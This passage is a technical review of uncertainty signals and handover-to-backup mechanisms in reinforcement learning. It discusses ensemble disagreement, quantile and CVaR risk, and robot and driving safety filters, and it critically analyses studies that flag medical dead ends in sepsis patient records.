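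Changing α doesn't affect how inputs rank by disagreement, so the AUC of an alarm based on disagreement alone stays the same. But a lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the mean, so changing α can change what the agent does. The memorizing agent's bound of −0.72 kept it out of the lava when a wall blocked the way to the right. With a tenth of the disagreement and the same mean, the bound would be 0.16 − 2 × 0.044 = 0.07, and the agent would step into the lava. This sensitivity to scale may partly explain why the maze agents needed penalties of four or eight standard deviations.

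Young notes that earlier work by Osband and colleagues showed how to make the spread meaningful. Designers have to draw the starting weights from a distribution that reflects actual beliefs about the task, then train in a way that preserves those beliefs where there are no data. Randomized prior networks are a practical step toward this, but someone still has to know what range of values is plausible for an unexplored cell.

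### Networks that are wrong together

Even a well-scaled ensemble misses errors that all its members share. The networks learn from the same recordings, so one mislabeled reward can mislead them all, as the orange shortcuts misled the confidently wrong agent. Recent studies outside reinforcement learning have measured how common these shared errors are.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that pass information between connected points, such as sensors in a road system. Ensemble members that started from different random weights made nearly identical predictions. They still agreed when the inputs shifted away from the training data and their errors grew. Using an ensemble improved the usual score for probability forecasts by less than 3%. According to the study, part of the problem is the design of these networks, which smooths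 out differences between members. Q-networks usually have a different design and may not behave the same way, but the result shows that starting from different random weights doesn't guarantee that members will make different mistakes.

A simple statistic for such failures appears in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025). It compares every pair of networks on every test case and counts how often both give the same wrong answer:

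average wrong agreement = same wrong answers / all comparisons

Five networks form ten pairs, so three test images give 30 comparisons. If 12 of them are shared mistakes, the wrong agreement is 0.4. The statistic could be adapted to value functions by checking only whether each network gives an action a positive or a negative value. At the lava cell, the confidently wrong agent's five networks would score 1, the worst possible result. Unlike disagreement, wrong agreement can't be computed without the correct answers, so an engineer can measure it in a test but not while the agent is running.

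*Wrong Together* (2026) directly measures the shared part of the error in ensembles of models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. All the models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country.

Disagreement among the models identified wrong estimates better when they estimated the difference between two cases (AUC 0.87) than when they estimated an absolute level (AUC 0.71). A likely reason is that subtraction cancels a constant error that the models share. If every model's estimates are 0.3 too high for both cases, the estimated difference is still correct.

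Something similar may help a Q-network, because an agent chooses actions by comparing their values. An error that raises Q(left) and Q(right) equally doesn't affect the choice. But overvaluing lava raises only the value of the action that leads to it, so this error can change which action the agent chooses.

Outside evidence can correct shared errors. *Wrong Together* used real answers from seven countries to estimate the models' common bias on each question, then subtracted that bias from the models' estimates for other countries. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, but it rose to 0.246 when the biases subtracted came from unrelated questions. Correcting a value function in the same way would require observed outcomes that include some harmful ones, which recordings of a careful driver or doctor may not contain.

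## Handing over control in driving, robot assembly and video streaming

When nobody can correct an agent's estimates in advance, an engineer can still limit how much depends on them by leaving the agent in control only while its uncertainty is low. Above a threshold, control passes to a person or to a *backup policy*, a simpler rule that the engineer considers safer. This helps if uncertainty crosses the threshold in the right situations and the person or backup policy then does better than the agent would have.

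Three early studies, from 2020 and 2021, used different signals to trigger the alarm. Work from 2025 and 2026 has reused and tested their ideas.

### Two kinds of spread at a blind intersection

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained an agent to drive a simulated 12-metre truck across an intersection where obstacles blocked its view. Every second, the agent chose to stop, keep its speed or go. It received a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. The other cars did not react to the truck, which made collisions more common and differences between agents easier to measure.

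Some of the uncertainty here is aleatoric: a car may be hidden behind an obstacle, or a visible car may turn off instead of crossing. The agent therefore learns a distribution over returns in the form of *quantiles*. The 0.1 quantile, for example, is the return that the worst 10% of outcomes fall below. Ten networks each estimate 32 quantiles for every action, with randomized priors that help them to disagree where data are thin. The agent computes two spreads from these numbers:

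known chance = variance across quantiles of (the average over networks)

ignorance = variance across networks of (the average over quantiles)

Averaging over a network's quantiles gives its ordinary Q-value, so the second spread is the usual ensemble disagreement. Averaging over the networks first leaves the range of outcomes they jointly predict. The table shows how the two spreads differ in a simplified case with three networks. Each spread is a standard deviation for the action "go".

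| Situation | What the networks predict | Mean | Known chance | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind crossing, well practiced | All: 8 in 90% of runs, −10 in 10% | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Speeding car, never met | 8, 8 and −10, each with certainty | 2 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Unavoidable crash, well known | All: −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeding car that all misjudge | All: 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Each spread has its own threshold, and the backup policy takes over if either spread exceeds its threshold. Neither does in the last two rows. This does no harm in the third row, because the low mean already keeps the truck back, but in the fourth row the truck drives into the car.

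The backup policy stops the truck if it can still stop before the intersection. Otherwise it follows the agent's choice, because always braking could leave the truck standing in the path of traffic. At its full speed of 15 m/s, with braking limited to 3 m/s², the truck needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop, so an alarm raised closer to the intersection than that does not change what the truck does.

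### Collisions that the agent accepted

In sparse traffic, an agent trained to maximize its average return drove through at full speed whenever it saw no cars, and collided in 10.8% of test runs. It did this even though it had learned of the risk. In one run that ended in a collision with a hidden car, the agent's quantiles included a small probability of a negative return throughout.

The discount factor helps explain why the agent took the risk. At 0.95 per second, a reward of 10 is worth about 4.4 after a fast crossing of 15.8 seconds and 2.9 after a cautious one of 24 seconds, so caution lowers the return by about 1.5 points in every run. A collision loses about 9 points compared with a safe crossing, but because only one run in ten ends in a collision, the average loss is about 1 point per run. An agent can represent a danger accurately and still drive into it because its designers made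 speed worth more than the risk.

One remedy is to have the agent maximize *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. If we treat the blind crossing in the table as ten equally likely outcomes, nine of 8 and one of −10, the mean is 6.2, and the worst half, four 8s and the −10, averages 4.4. If a cautious crossing were worth 5 for certain, an agent with α = 1 would cross blind, and an agent with α = 0.5 would be cautious. In the experiment, training with α = 0.5 cut collisions to 0.1% and raised the crossing time to 24.0 seconds.

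The other remedy uses the thresholds without changing training. Hoel and colleagues tested it in dense traffic, with 1,000 runs for each of five trained agents.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Quantile ensemble, no thresholds | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Chance threshold of 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Chance threshold of 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
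| Chance threshold of 1.5, ignorance threshold of 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Removing the last collisions added another 24 seconds per crossing with the chance threshold alone, but less than 2 seconds when the ignorance threshold was added. The researchers suspect that some dangerous situations were so rare in training that the networks still disagreed about them. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the two signals serve different purposes, although it is based on about three collisions per 1,000 runs.

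An engineer can adjust a threshold after training, but must train a new agent for each value of CVaR's α. Lowering α in a trained agent makes it judge its current options by the risks of later actions it would no longer take. Unlike CVaR, however, a threshold needs a backup policy.

### Cars faster than any in training

To test the ignorance signal separately, the researchers started the truck close to the intersection with a clear view, so that no cars were hidden. Cars had driven at up to 15 m/s in training, and the researchers raised this limit in steps to 25 m/s. Without an ignorance threshold, collisions rose sharply with speed. With a strict threshold, they stayed close to zero, but more runs ended after 100 seconds with the truck still waiting. In one example, a car approached at 23 m/s. The agent without the threshold pulled out and caused a crash, while the agent with it stopped.

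Faster cars are both more unfamiliar and more dangerous, so the test doesn't separate novelty from danger. A test with unusually slow cars could.

The number of networks and the strength of the priors had little effect on how well the agent drove in familiar traffic but a large effect on whether it detected the fast cars. An engineer who tested only in ordinary traffic could therefore approve an agent that fails to recognize danger.

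### Risk in a familiar place

A robot that assembles parts can fail in places it has visited many times. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses separate tests to decide when the robot should call for help. The robot learns by imitating a person, calls that person when it needs help, and trains on the corrections.

The first trigger is novelty. Several copies of the policy learn from different random samples of the demonstrations, and the robot calls for help when the movements they propose differ too much. The second trigger is risk:

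risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q here estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task, discounted for delay.

The argument for a second trigger is that novelty doesn't measure how precise a movement has to be. The paper's examples are bringing a fork close to someone's mouth and placing an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbors. The robot may be very familiar with such a *bottleneck*, and the copies of its policy may agree to within a few millimetres. That would be more than enough in open space, but at the bottleneck a difference that small may make the robot fail.

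The argument for keeping novelty as a criterion is that the risk estimate is a learned value function, so it can be trusted only near the states it was trained on. The robot calls for help in any unfamiliar state, whatever the estimated risk, and uses the risk estimate to decide only in familiar states.

To get control back, the robot has to propose an action close to the person's, and its estimated risk has to be below the median for the states it has visited. This is stricter than the condition for staying in control, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

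The supervisor sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds directly. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the values the robot has recorded. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a call in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. The workload is predictable, but the threshold marks the states that are riskiest for that particular robot, so a robot that nearly always succeeds would make about as many calls as one that often fails.

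Discounting also makes a state look riskier the further it is from success. If γ were 0.99, a state 100 steps from certain success would have a Q of 0.37 and so a "risk" of 0.63. Hoque's measure also tracks task failure rather than harm, so it would rate a robot as low-risk if it reliably finished its assembly but broke something along the way. *SafeLoop* (2026), on a later robot monitor, reserves *hazard* for events that threaten damage or loss of control, and excludes ordinary failures such as a missed grasp.

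### Taking one trigger away

In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The table compares the full system with versions that each lacked one trigger, and with a version in which the person watched constantly and decided when to step in.

| Trigger for help | Success alone | Success with a person on call | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
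| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
| The person decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |

The first column measures how much the robot learned, not how well it warns. The robot with only the novelty trigger received less than a fifth as many human actions as the full system, which may explain part of the gap between 73 and 49. But the robot with only the risk trigger received nearly as many as the full system and did no better than the novelty-only robot, so the timing of the handovers must have mattered too.

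The second column comes closer to testing the alarm. The two robots with a single trigger did equally well alone, but with help the one with the novelty trigger succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and the one with the risk trigger in only 12. The risk trigger also produced fewer calls per successful run, 0.33 compared with 1.39 for the novelty trigger. Adding risk to novelty raised successes from 18 to 20, which could easily be luck with so few runs. The experiment supports using both signals to choose what to teach, but it gives only weak evidence that the risk estimate improves the alarm in a trained robot.

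Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three robots at once while playing a card-matching game. With the two triggers, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the best earlier methods, and the participants found more pairs of cards.

A later method, *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025), drops the risk estimate. It draws a tube around an expert's paths, and the expert steps in when the learner strays too far from the tube's center. In four simulated tasks, this needed fewer changes of control than an earlier method. If the tube is too narrow, the method deteriorates into plain copying of the expert, and if it is too wide, training ends early with a mediocre policy. By Hoque's argument, no choice of width would help at a bottleneck in the middle of the tube.

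### Three triggers for one video player

The clearest comparison of signals comes from video streaming, which involves no physical danger. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) studies Pensieve, an agent that chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds of a streamed video. If the quality is too high for the connection, playback stops to load. The backup was an established simple rule called Buffer-Based.

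They tested three triggers for switching to the backup:

- **State novelty:** a detector trained on recent connection speeds classifies the current ones as unusual.
- **Policy disagreement:** five separately trained agents give different probabilities for the next action.
- **Value disagreement:** five value functions, all trained on the behavior of one agent, give different estimates.

A strict trigger would look safer than a lenient one whatever signal it used, so the researchers set the thresholds to make all three versions perform equally well on the kind of network used in training. They then tested all 30 mismatched pairs of training and test data from six datasets, two recorded on mobile networks and four artificial.

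A score of 0 matches choosing the video quality at random, and a score of 1 matches the backup. If random choice earned −50 points on some network and the backup earned 100, an agent that earned 25 would score 0.5. Pensieve beat the backup when the training and test data matched. When they differed, it usually scored below 1, and on some pairs of datasets it scored below 0. Agents trained on two of the datasets beat the backup in one of ten tests.

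All three triggers had a better mean, median and worst result than Pensieve alone. Policy disagreement did worst overall. Its mean was below 0, so on average it did worse than random choice, and its worst result was far below those of the other two. But its median was slightly higher than theirs, so a few very bad pairs must have pulled its mean down. State novelty had the highest mean and the least bad worst result, and value disagreement had the highest single result.

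Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies. If so, the agents would disagree even on familiar networks. A trigger based on their disagreement would then have needed a lenient threshold to perform as well there as the other triggers, which would explain why it later missed real shifts. Policy entropy has the same weakness, because it can be high when an agent has two good moves. The value functions avoided the problem because they all evaluated the same agent. Disagreement about actions worked better in Hoque's robot, perhaps because the copies of its policy all imitated a human supervisor.

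The switching rule may also have hurt the results. Both ensemble triggers used the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps, not its level. If five agents disagreed strongly but by the same amount at every step, the variance would be zero and neither trigger would fire.

Using value disagreement as the signal for handing over control let Pensieve keep control on some unfamiliar networks, which helps when the agent performs well there. State novelty is the more conservative signal. Neither was best on every measure, and the study didn't test the two together.

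### Errors that pass both thresholds

An agent with separate signals for known danger and for ignorance can still miss a hazard if it doesn't know the hazard but is sure about it anyway. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how this can happen in a robot that plans with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action.

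In a small example, a simulated car had to avoid a region that its training data didn't cover. When the world model predicted the car's path into the region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe, ordinary-looking place. A detector of known danger doesn't flag that prediction. A novelty detector that examines only the predicted scene doesn't flag it either, because the scene is familiar even though the step that led to it is not.

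The researchers therefore measured disagreement among networks that predict the step. In a test where every unsafe state was missing from the data, a filter that used this disagreement detected 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for one that checked only whether the predicted scene was familiar. The dangerous states were again the novel ones, but the comparison between the two filters is still fair.

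They then ran 1,000 trials in which a simulated robot arm tried to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. A learned backup policy took over when the robot was heading for a known failure or for a step that the model couldn't predict reliably.

| Filter | Failures | Timeouts | Steps under the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
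| Unfamiliar steps only | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The combination did better than either part. The third version also learned only from successful runs, so its signal is not the only difference. A variant that did not separate uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance failed slightly less often, in 18% of attempts, but timed out in 28%. Separating the two kinds prevented many needless interventions.

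Even so, one in five attempts failed with both signals in place. Seo and colleagues point out that a prediction can be wrong in a familiar situation, and that their ensemble is separate from the world model. The ensemble may therefore miss the world model's own uncertainty.

Risk estimates can also be too high outside their training data. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) tested a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, its failure predictors caught at least 99.3% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps ahead. On a physical model, the predicted risk rose before failures but also during successful runs, where it often passed the 50% warning level. Hoque's rule would call a person in such a case only if a novelty signal detected the change from simulation to hardware.

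Which errors a system makes depends on how it combines its signals. The truck and the assembly robot hand over control when *either* signal is high. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* flags a failure only when *both* the observation is unfamiliar and action entropy is high, because a robot often copes with an unfamiliar scene. *EqC* (2026) makes the same point and adds that robots also fail in ordinary scenes, for example when an object slips.

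Across five robot tasks, a rule that required both signals caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. With the same thresholds, a rule that accepted either signal caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. With a less sensitive type of threshold, the "either" rule caught 93% of failures and raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs, while the "both" rule caught only 59% of failures. The "both" rule cannot catch a robot that acts decisively in a scene it has misread, or one that hesitates at a familiar bottleneck.

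### When the backup does worse

A good alarm can still make a system less safe. The effect of a handover on the overall failure rate is

change = share of cases with an alarm × (backup's failure rate in those cases − agent's failure rate in those cases)

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives by the agent's epistemic uncertainty, estimated with dropout. The failure rate rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth of drives to 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. After a simple conversion, the uncertainty estimates also gave well-calibrated probabilities of failure on new maps, with an average error of 1.4 percentage points.

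Even in the most uncertain tenth of drives, the agent completed about 85% without failure. A backup that took over these drives and failed in 5% of them would lower the overall failure rate by about one percentage point. One that failed in 20% would raise it by half a point, even though the alarm would be just as good.

An overly cautious backup can reduce collisions but leave the car making little progress. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tested a driving planner that scores thousands of possible paths. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the scores across five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. When uncertainty was too high, the backup replaced the chosen path with the closest of 20 paths that score well on average. The share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to 99.7%, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to 8.2 and the overall score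 from 90.3 to 64.2. Three other uncertainty measures led to similar losses, so the backup probably contributed more to them than the uncertainty measure did.

The alarm caught 62.8% of failures, the best of the four measures. This figure is hard to connect with the losses. Sima and colleagues report that 15.6% of scenes in the detection test were failures with a score of 0, so the planner can't have averaged more than 84.4 on that test. The two results must therefore come from different conditions, although the paper presents them for the same planner and benchmark.

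The researchers prefer an alternative without a backup. It adjusts the planner slightly during driving so that the planner's scores favor one direction more clearly, which raised the overall score to 92.6. In one of their examples, the adjustment failed because the planner was too confident in a bad path, so this approach doesn't solve confident errors either.

Simply stopping can work where waiting is usually safe. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross intersections without traffic lights. Like the truck's agent, the car's agent had separate thresholds for ignorance and known chance, and exceeding either one brought in an expert program during training. The researchers measured chance only among the worst outcomes of the chosen action, so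 a chance of an unusually good outcome didn't count as risk.

In fairly dense traffic, expert advice raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 73.5% when the expert stayed in control for several steps. When the expert advised one step at a time, the rate was 67.3%, presumably because a single correction shows the agent too little of a maneuver.

The finished car had no expert to hand control to, so it braked to a stop when the chance signal exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. Overall success rose from 73.5% to 76.1%, which is within the variation between runs. The rise in the densest traffic, from 60.7% to 67.2%, is more convincing, though nearly a third of those crossings still failed. Only the chance signal triggered the stop, so the result doesn't show whether the ignorance signal would have helped as well.

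Stopping or retreating isn't safe everywhere. The blood-vessel robot pulled its wire back when the predicted risk stayed high, but the researchers didn't test the robot without this response for comparison. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* warns that pulling back could prolong the procedure, scrape the vessel wall repeatedly or interrupt a recovery, and recommends keeping a human operator in charge.

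The right response also depends on what caused the alarm. A survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), finds that the field has no systematic account of which signals should lead to which interventions. An alarm may justify stopping, backtracking or calling a person, but it doesn't show whether the robot needs a new plan or only a small correction.

All these systems assume that a safe action still exists when the alarm goes off. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adds a safety layer to simulated driving agents, states this assumption. The truck at full speed has a safe action only until it is 37.5 metres from the stop line.

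## Value estimates that flag points of no return

Once the truck at full speed is closer than 37.5 metres to the intersection, braking can't keep it out. If speeding up would also end in a crash, the truck has reached a *dead end*, a state from which no actions can avoid the bad outcome, though it may still be several steps away. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) searched intensive-care records for medical dead ends, conditions in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method bases its warning on the level of a value estimate and does not measure disagreement.

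### One value for death and one for recovery

The method trains two Q-networks on the same records. The first receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. The second receives 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither discounts later rewards, so perfectly learned values would be probabilities:

−Q_D(s, a) = lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a

Q_R(s, a) = highest achievable probability of recovery after treatment a

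Both assume the best possible care at every later step. Suppose a treatment leads to a dead end half the time, and otherwise to a state where the best care still leaves a 20% chance of death. The lowest achievable probability of death is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so Q_D is −0.6.

Fatemi and colleagues prove that a state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every treatment. This equivalence would fail if Q_D were discounted. With γ = 0.9, a certain death ten steps away would have a value of −0.35 and look like a 35% risk of death.

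They also prove that, to limit risky treatments, a policy should choose each treatment with a probability of at most 1 + Q_D, which is 40% in the example. Under this rule, the policy chooses a treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death at most 20% of the time.

If every stay ends in death or recovery, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so the second network adds no information in theory. In practice, both networks make errors, and the method raises a flag only when both values fall below their thresholds.

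The researchers first tried the idea on a small grid. Whatever the agent does in one region of it, it is pushed toward a fatal exit over a random number of steps. Even before training had finished, thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most dead-end cells from the rest. But the agent observed only its own position, so, like the offline agent on the lava grid, it would fail a test that moved the hazard.

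### Flags in 19,611 hospital stays

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). But too much fluid in the early hours of severe sepsis can raise the risk of death, according to MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*.

The records cover 19,611 patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 1,881 died. Each record spans up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 44 measurements per step and 25 possible treatments (five doses of fluid combined with five of vasopressor). The researchers tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors whose records they had kept out of training.

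A red flag requires a Q_D of −0.25 or lower and a Q_R of 0.75 or lower. A yellow flag uses thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85 and is meant as an earlier, less certain warning. The method flags a treatment based on that treatment's own values. It flags a patient's state based on the median values over all 25 treatments, because the highest value is most likely to be an overestimate.

The criterion for these flags is weaker than the definition of a dead end. A red flag means that at least 13 of the 25 treatments have an estimated death risk of 25% or more, so up to 12 could have an estimated risk below 25%. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as exact dead ends.

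| Hours before the record ends | Survivors, red | Survivors, yellow | Non-survivors, red | Non-survivors, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| 48 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 24 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 14.7% | 17.1% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

The yellow columns must exclude patients with a red flag, since a looser threshold would otherwise flag at least as many people. About 40% of non-survivors therefore had a red or yellow flag four hours before the end, and about 12% had one two days before. Few survivors had a flag at any given moment, and only 0.5% of survivors kept a red flag for more than eight hours.

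For patients who died, the record may end hours or days before death, and these records include cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. Some warnings therefore came longer before death than the table suggests, but the networks may also have learned to predict decisions to stop treatment. For one non-survivor whose record the paper follows closely, nurses noted that the family was leaning toward comfort care only. Fatemi and colleagues cite such notes as confirmation that dead ends exist, but the notes are equally consistent with people having judged, rightly or wrongly, that further treatment was hopeless.

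A correct red flag also comes too late, because by definition no treatment will help. A useful warning has to come in the state just before, where at least one treatment still works, and the yellow threshold is an attempt to flag that state.

### Ten hours earlier, with more false alarms

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces each single value with a distribution over returns. Its alarm uses the CVaR of that distribution, where α is again the fraction of worst outcomes counted. It also adds a pessimistic penalty to training. On 6,188 patients from the same hospital, the paper reports that warnings came ten hours earlier on average than with the original method.

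The AUC for telling non-survivors from survivors rose from 0.663 to 0.791. Adding only the penalty gave 0.769, and adding only the distributions gave 0.774, so either change alone achieves more than four fifths of the gain. When the researchers made the new method more pessimistic by raising the penalty's weight above 0.2, it did worse than the original. With three quarters of the training data, the AUC was only 0.702, about the same as with one quarter, so some of the final jump may come from settings tuned on the full dataset.

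The ten hours are harder to interpret because the two methods used different thresholds. The table shows how many test patients received a flag at any time during their stay.

| Method | Non-survivors flagged | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.7% | 11.0% |
| New, α = 1 | 58.1% | 16.3% |
| New, α = 0.5 | 77.2% | 34.0% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 91.0% | 69.6% |

The original method flagged more survivors (118) than non-survivors (68), since far more patients survive. With α = 0.1, the new method flagged about 745 survivors and 152 non-survivors, so five in six flagged patients lived. A method this sensitive will also flag patients earlier. Killian and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and leave the choice of α to clinicians, but they don't compare lead times at equal false-alarm rates.

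A short calculation suggests that the distributions matter less than they seem to. Without discounting, the return in the death problem is either −1 or 0. If the probability of death is p, then

CVaR = −min(p/α, 1)

With α = 0.1, the threshold of −0.5 corresponds to p = 5%. The plain average would give the same alarm if the cutoff for estimated risk were 5% instead of the original method's 15%. Perfectly learned distributions would therefore add no information about who is in danger, so the better AUC must come from how the networks learn, for example from smaller errors in the estimates.

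### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

A value learned from patient records reflects which patients received a treatment as well as the treatment's effect. Suppose 200 patients have identical measurements, but a doctor at the bedside can tell that half of them are sicker. The doctor gives most of the sicker patients a high dose of vasopressor.

| Doctor's impression | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
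| Worse | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Better | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 12 of 80 die (15%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 die (33%) | 22 of 100 die (22%) |

The high dose lowers the risk by ten percentage points in both groups but looks more dangerous when the groups are combined. A network that receives only the measurements would learn a Q_D of −0.33 for the high dose and −0.22 for the low one, so at the red threshold it would flag the high dose, even though that dose saves lives.

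*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines an *unmeasured confounder* as an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the reward, such as the doctor's impression here. Ensemble disagreement wouldn't reveal it, because with enough records of this kind, every network in the ensemble would converge to −0.33 and −0.22 and be wrong about which dose is safer.

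An analyst can instead assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors affect treatment and outcome, then calculate the range of values possible within that limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes this approach and advises against trusting the estimate when the range is wide. The analyst has to use medical judgment to set the limit, because it can't be determined from the records.

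The sepsis study is open to this objection. Fatemi and colleagues report that 12.2% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before the end were detrimental. But at that point, 10.6% of non-survivors were in a red-flagged state, where most of the other treatments looked bad too. Closer to the end, flagged states outnumbered flagged treatments. A flag on a treatment may therefore mainly reflect how ill the patient was.

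The researchers reply that survivors and non-survivors started out similar. They took 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors who had each been flagged at least once, and aligned their records at their first flag. Before that flag, the two groups had similar value estimates and similar SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure. Afterward, the survivors improved and the non-survivors deteriorated. The researchers also found that 89.3% of non-survivors had no flag in their first eight hours.

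The selection explains part of that similarity, since a patient with much lower values would have raised a flag sooner. The matching SOFA scores are better evidence, but they can't rule out differences that a doctor notices and the score omits.

Fatemi and colleagues' second reply is that better treatments were available, because the treatments patients received had clearly lower values than the fifth best of the 25. But the records don't show what those alternatives would have done for the same patients, so the alternatives' values are extrapolations. The 2021 networks were trained without the pessimism that would have kept such extrapolations low. Fatemi and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with the lack of data from a second hospital and of clinician review.

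The flags may not tell doctors anything new. In the paper's charts, value estimates and vital signs worsened four to eight hours before the first flag. The caption notes that doctors sharply increased both fluids and vasopressors at that same point, apparently because they had noticed the decline. This casts doubt on Killian's statement to MIT News that the model is "almost eight hours ahead of a doctor's recognition of a patient's deterioration." The networks' input also includes the SOFA score and the most recent treatment, so a flag may partly duplicate the doctors' own assessment.

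In *Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 7,792 patients with septic shock, a more severe condition in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Twenty-four hours before death, it flagged 8.3% of non-survivors' treatments and 0.7% of survivors'. Four hours before death, the figures were 29.7% and 2.1%. The study is only a weak replication because the data come from the same Boston hospital and the researchers adjusted the thresholds on the test patients.

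The study also illustrates the confounding, because non-survivors were sicker (a median SOFA score of 9, compared with 6 for survivors) and received higher doses of both treatments. One non-survivor got a large dose of vasopressor to stop a fall in blood pressure, then deteriorated quickly and triggered the alarm. Yang and colleagues present this case as a sign that the method works, but it would look the same if the dose had been the right response to a patient who was already collapsing.

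More recent work responds to the problem by testing such systems differently. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which studies stroke treatment in a registry of 129,000 patients, warns that the reward itself can be confounded, because survival depends heavily on how ill a patient was to begin with. Its stress test scores the treatments after removing the part of the outcome that a patient's prognosis already predicts. The paper does not present the result as a measurement of the treatments' effects.

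A randomized trial, the medical counterpart of moving the lava, would tell us more. Patients in the same condition would receive different treatments by chance, so the doctor's impression could no longer influence the choice. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, acknowledges that nobody has studied how the flags affect care or patients' outcomes.

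### A robot that checks its way back

An agent that can experiment avoids much of this difficulty, because it finds out for itself what its actions do. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots with two policies. A *forward policy* attempts the task, and a *reset policy* tries to bring the robot back to where it started. Before the robot carries out an action, the algorithm checks the reset policy's Q-value for it. If

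Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

the robot aborts the attempt and the reset policy takes over. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is roughly the probability of getting back.

The method was meant to reduce *hard resets*, in which a person has to put the robot back. In one task, an arm could knock a puck out of reach, and in two others, a running or walking robot could go over a cliff. On the puck task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half the hard resets. The running robot needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and earned more reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff. On a small grid, making the threshold stricter by raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning.

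A reset value measures what the reset policy can currently do, so early in training it may be low only because the policy is unskilled, not because the agent has reached a dead end. As the policy improves, the agent may go further. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the method also has to learn from some accidents, because an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one.

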